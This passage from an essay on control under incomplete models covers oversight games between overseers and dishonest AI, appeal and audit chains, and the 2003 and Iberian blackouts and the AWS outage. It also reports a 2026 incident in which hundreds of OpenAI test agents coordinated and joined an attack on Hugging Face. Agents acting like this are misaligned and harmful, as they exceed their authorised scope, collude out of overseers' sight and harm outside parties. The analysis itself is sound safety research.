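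Engels and colleagues also tested single stages and multiplied the results, which assumes that the stages are independent. In a real chain, if an overseer approved a dishonest system, that system would oversee the next stage. Even if the overseer won its game, it would have shown only that it stopped its opponent that time, which is a weak reason to trust the opponent to oversee the next stage. But people overseeing a real system could combine several kinds of check and restrict what it can do, so they might do better than the games suggest. The most useful part of the model is its condition that stages help only when overseeing is sufficiently easier than evading.

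### Appeal courts and outside auditors

Legal systems stop the regress by rule. Someone who loses a case can appeal, perhaps more than once, but eventually reaches a court that no other court can overrule. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, remarked in 1953 that the Court was infallible only because it was final. Settling a dispute is valuable in itself, but the finality of a decision is no evidence that it is correct. Final courts can also depart from their own earlier decisions. In 1966 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court for most cases, announced that it would no longer always follow its precedents.

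More appeals do little good when every court relies on the same mistaken evidence. Many American juries convicted people because an eyewitness had picked out the wrong person. Appeal courts mainly review whether a trial followed the law, and often let these verdicts stand. Since 1989, DNA tests have cleared hundreds of convicted people in the United States by providing a kind of evidence that the original trials had not used.

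Outside auditors check a company's accounts independently of its managers, but someone then has to check the auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect audit firms and putting it under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress oversees the commission, and voters can replace members of Congress. Many of those voters work for the audited companies or own shares in them, so the chain of oversight eventually leads back to the companies it started with.

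Institutions therefore settle individual disputes but leave people outside to judge whether the standard itself is right. Those people may know nothing about accounting, but they notice when their pensions disappear. This check is slow, and it works only if they survive the mistake and still have the power to change the rules. Enron's employees and shareholders lost billions of dollars, but they could still demand a new law.

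## What failures in power grids, cloud services and AI agents show

Engineers run power grids and large computer services with models they know are incomplete, and on most days nothing goes badly wrong. After a serious failure, investigators often publish a detailed account. Readers can use it to check whether a gap in a model caused the failure, how large the gap was, and what ended the failure.

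### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power, some for four days. Grid operators' basic rule is that the grid must be able to survive the loss of any single line or generator and, within 30 minutes, be ready to survive another. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that at 15:05 the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 separate failures, so it met the first part of this rule.

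The first of three major lines in northern Ohio failed less than a minute later, the second after another 26 minutes, and the third less than ten minutes after that. Each had touched a tree that FirstEnergy, which owned the lines, had let grow too tall. The first line was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Lines sag as they heat up under heavier load, so each failure could make the next more likely, although the investigators blamed the height of the trees far more than the sag.

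FirstEnergy's operators missed most of this. Their alarm software had stopped working at about 14:14, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the lines were working normally. When a neighbouring company called about a line that had briefly disconnected, an operator dismissed the call because his screens showed no disconnection. The regional coordinator might have caught the problem, but its analysis software wasn't producing results either. The coordinator did not learn that the first line had failed until its staff read the logs that evening.

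The operators therefore didn't know how tall the trees were or whether their alarms were working. Not knowing about the alarms mattered more, because the operators had an hour to act between the first line failure and the start of the rapid cascade. The investigators thought that even at about 15:46, cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. That was less than a quarter of the area's demand, and about a fortieth of the 61,800 MW eventually lost.

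Neither fact would have been hard to obtain. Someone could have measured the trees from the ground. Alarm software can send a signal every minute to show that it is running. With this small conservative model, operators treat two minutes of silence as a warning that the alarm may have failed, rather than as a sign that the grid is normal.

The rapid cascade took about six minutes. By 16:12 so many lines had disconnected that the affected region had split into separate islands, some of which kept their power. The disconnections spread the failure, but they also protected the areas beyond the affected region, and crews could use the parts that still worked to restart the rest.

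### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 happened much faster. It was a failure to control voltage, which depends partly on reactive power, the power that flows back and forth between equipment and an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage.

Shortly after noon, the grid had two episodes of oscillation. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. From 12:32, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and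 Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the cut removed about 100 units of absorption just as the grid needed more.

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives a timeline of what followed. At 12:32:57, protective equipment near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation because the voltage was too high. That generation had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage at other plants. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco, and soon afterwards Spain and Portugal blacked out.

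The grid normally corrects its voltage through negative feedback, but here each disconnection led to more. The safety margin was also very thin, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts and some Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage. Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts. About 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was unused at 12:32. Staff had to switch the reactors on by hand, which takes far longer than the 38 seconds left once the cascade was under way.

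Operators also lacked some important measurements. The main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts when the first generation disconnected, which is within even the Portuguese limit. But protective relays often measure voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where the operator may have no reading. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, operators also had almost no data on rooftop solar panels, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose. The automatic emergency plans cut off customers as intended, but their designers had planned for a shortage of power. Albustami and Taha list such disconnections among the things that raised the voltage in the final minute.

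Albustami and Taha built a partial model to find out whether one could have given warning, and tested it on a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes that reproduces the Iberian mechanism. For each possible event, the model estimates whether the voltage at any relay will pass its limit before the available controls can respond. They compared it with full simulations of 74 events. With relays that waited one second before disconnecting a plant, 33 of these events caused further disconnections, and the model flagged all 33. It also flagged 11 harmless events. It declared 25 events safe, and none of the plants it had cleared disconnected in those events.

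This is good evidence that a simplified model can detect such a danger, but Albustami and Taha designed theirs after the blackout, when everyone knew which danger to look for. The model can leave out most of the grid's detail with little harm, but it needs the voltage at the relays. On four other test grids, it could certify 110 of 185 events as safe when it had readings from the plants' side of the transformers, and none when it had only readings from the main grid.

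The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the Spanish grid operator had already recognised that renewable plants should help control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. In this respect, the operator understood the grid better than it could control it.

There is still no complete record of the incident. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that some plants had no recordings of why they disconnected, and that clocks at different sites were not synchronized closely enough to put every event in order. The panel's 49 experts were nevertheless able to identify the mechanism and recommend remedies such as automatic reactors and plants that respond to voltage.

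### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its failure on the night of 19 October 2025 started in northern Virginia, in the software that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service. Because AWS is always adding and replacing machines, one program keeps producing new plans for which machines the address should point to. Three other programs, called Enactors, carry out the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that the service can survive the loss of any one.

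AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the Enactors collided. Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. One was running unusually slowly, and in the meantime a second applied a much newer plan and began deleting plans that were long out of date. Relying on its outdated check, the slow Enactor replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan, which left the service with no address and prevented every Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers had to repair the record by hand and finished 2 hours and 37 minutes after the fault began.

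Both Enactors worked as programmed. The slow one lacked only one current fact, which plan was in use when it wrote. A second check at the moment of writing would have helped, but a larger model would not have. The two copies failed because they interfered with each other, not because they shared a defect, so a single Enactor would have avoided this failure.

Other safeguards then made the outage worse. AWS runs health checks that take faulty machines out of service. Some healthy new machines failed these checks because they had not yet received their network settings. As machines dropped out and came back, the checking system became overloaded and began to remove capacity from whole zones. Engineers ended this part of the outage by turning off automatic removal. AWS's support site had a bypass for when an account system did not respond, but that night the system returned wrong responses,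 and the site locked out legitimate customers.

The damage also had limits. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could use those copies. AWS had divided its service into sections that depend little on one another, and most of these divisions stopped the failure from spreading.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, most of it after the engineers had restored the address. It continued partly because of a metastable failure, in which a temporary event pushes a system into a bad state that then sustains itself. Retries are a common cause of such failures.

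Suppose a service can answer 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. If more than 100 arrive in one second, all the answers come too late to be useful. Customers' software then retries a second later, up to twice. The table shows what happens to the service after a one-second surge.

| Second | New requests | Retries | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | All answered |
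| 1 | 120 | 0 | 120 | All too late |
| 2 | 80 | 120 | 200 | All too late |
| 3 | 80 | 200 | 280 | All too late |
| 4 and after | 80 | 160 | 240 | All too late |

After the first second, demand is back to normal and well within capacity, yet the service never recovers because failed requests keep it overloaded. If requests succeed, there are no retries and the load stays at 80, but if they fail, each produces two more and the load stays at 240. The service would recover by itself only with fewer than 34 new requests per second, because 33 requests and their retries total 99, just below the capacity of 100.

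An operator can end the failure by admitting only 30 new requests per second. The total falls to 190, then 140, then 90, at which point every request succeeds and normal traffic can return. The designer can also prevent the failure by making the software retry only one failed request in ten. In the first second after the surge, the service then receives 92 requests and can answer them all. But before the surge, the service looks the same under any retry rule. Neither months of smooth running at 80 requests per second nor a proof of stability that holds only near the normal operating point would reveal the second state.

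A similar failure occurred at AWS, where a management program must hold an up-to-date lease on each physical server before anyone can start new virtual machines on it. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When it came back, so many servers needed leases at once that attempts timed out before the program could complete them, and each failed attempt went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers eventually cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines that ran the program. All the leases were restored about three hours after the database recovered.

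In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were of this kind. Retries helped sustain more than half of the 22 failures, and engineers recovered from more than half by shedding load. It is encouraging that people who had never met such a failure could usually end it with so blunt a measure, although shedding load requires somebody who can turn customers away.

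### OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on a July incident involving OpenAI agents. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately during a test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

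As with the two departments, testing agents one at a time does not reveal how they affect one another, and the problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. If 1,200 departments each halve their own deviation at every step but also add 0.0005 of every other department's deviation, the total grows by about 10% per step. Someone who tested only two of them together would probably not notice any influence.

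Real agents do not follow such a simple rule, and one incident is little evidence of how often agents will coordinate. About 500 of the agents in this one did not join the attack. But the incident is enough to discredit the assumption that agents fail independently, an assumption that makes safety calculations much easier.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways their operators did not plan and often cannot see. They also have tight coupling, meaning that there is so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow called the accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common. He also thought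 that no organisation could manage both features well, because tight coupling requires central orders that people obey at once, while complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage it anyway, including air traffic control and the crews of aircraft carriers. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during the busiest flying, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant experience, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews rehearse constantly, keep backups for important equipment and people, and praise those who report their own mistakes. Researchers call such groups high-reliability organisations.

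Scott Sagan tested the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on the American nuclear weapons command, which looked like a strong case for high reliability because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or started an accidental war. He found a long series of near-accidents in its records, and safeguards had contributed to some of them. In 1968, for example, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. One of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and the aircraft together, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

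Sagan also cites the Fermi reactor near Detroit. Its designers added metal plates late in construction for extra protection, and in 1966 a piece came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. Suppose a backup cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.01%, but has a 0.2% chance of causing one itself. The total is then 0.21%, about twice what it was without the backup. The colliding Enactors are a recent example of backups causing a failure. Most backups presumably do more good than harm, but a designer has to count both effects. Defenders of high reliability can fairly point out that none of Sagan's near-accidents led to a nuclear explosion.

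Perrow's theory would lose support if, over a long period, complex, tightly coupled systems had no more accidents than other systems for the same amount of use. Researchers would have to classify the systems before looking at the records, because otherwise his supporters could decide afterwards that a safe system had been less tightly coupled than it seemed. Aviation already fits the theory poorly, since fatal accidents have become much rarer per flight while aircraft and air traffic have become more complicated.

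The high-reliability view would be hard to defend if organisations that followed these practices failed as often as similar ones that did not. The Berkeley group could not test this, because they chose organisations that already had good records. Their supporters can also dismiss counterexamples by saying that any organisation with a serious accident was never highly reliable.

The outages do not settle the dispute. Investigators of the 2003 blackout found seven violations of operating rules and concluded that it was preventable, which fits the high-reliability view. The collision at AWS is closer to what Perrow had in mind, because no one violated a rule and no component was broken. The Iberian blackout partly fits both views. Albustami and Taha think that nobody could have predicted its exact course, but that the thin margins and slow controls were visible beforehand. Operators who cannot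 forecast the path of a cascade can still widen the margins that any such cascade must exceed.

The two views are also partly compatible. Perrow did not say how often accidents would happen, so even if he is right, good practice could make them far rarer.

### What a list of failures leaves out

These cases are all failures, which people write about far more than normal operation. AWS promises a public account only when an event affects customers broadly and significantly. Four of the 15 AWS outages were metastable failures, but that proportion applies only to its worst outages and can't be used to estimate how often its services fail.

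Fatal air accidents and major blackouts are rare. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. For grids, UKERC quotes the engineer Keith Bell's estimate of one or two major outages a year worldwide. The Iberian blackout lasted up to 16 hours and was Europe's worst in more than 20 years. A region that had one such blackout every 20 years and no other interruptions would have power 99.99% of the time, even though the engineers running its grid never had a complete model of it.

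These figures are strong evidence that a controller with an incomplete model can keep control for a long time, but much weaker evidence about systems that must run without interruption. A 16-hour interruption every 20 years would be terrible for a supply of breathable air, but it is a good record for electricity because people can wait for the power to return.

It is also unclear how reliably people learn from failures, which determines whether the yearly risk falls. The 2003 investigators complained that the industry had no effective way to check whether anyone had carried out the recommendations from earlier blackouts. Congress made reliability standards enforceable two years later. The lessons of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe did not reach Spain before the Iberian blackout. Power Magazine reports that the two events had closely similar causes, and that the panel's first step was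 to amend recommendations from the 2024 investigation.

In most of these cases the failed system did not recover by itself. AWS needed engineers, and Hugging Face disclosed what OpenAI's agents had done before OpenAI traced the activity to them. In Spain, several attempts to restart the grid region by region failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours, some of it originally from France and Morocco. Ellen's self-sufficient machinery would cover the whole Earth, so a failure that made the planet unlivable would leave nobody outside to restart anything. The good record of grids and aircraft includes a great deal of outside repair, so we can't use it to judge how well control would work without such repair.
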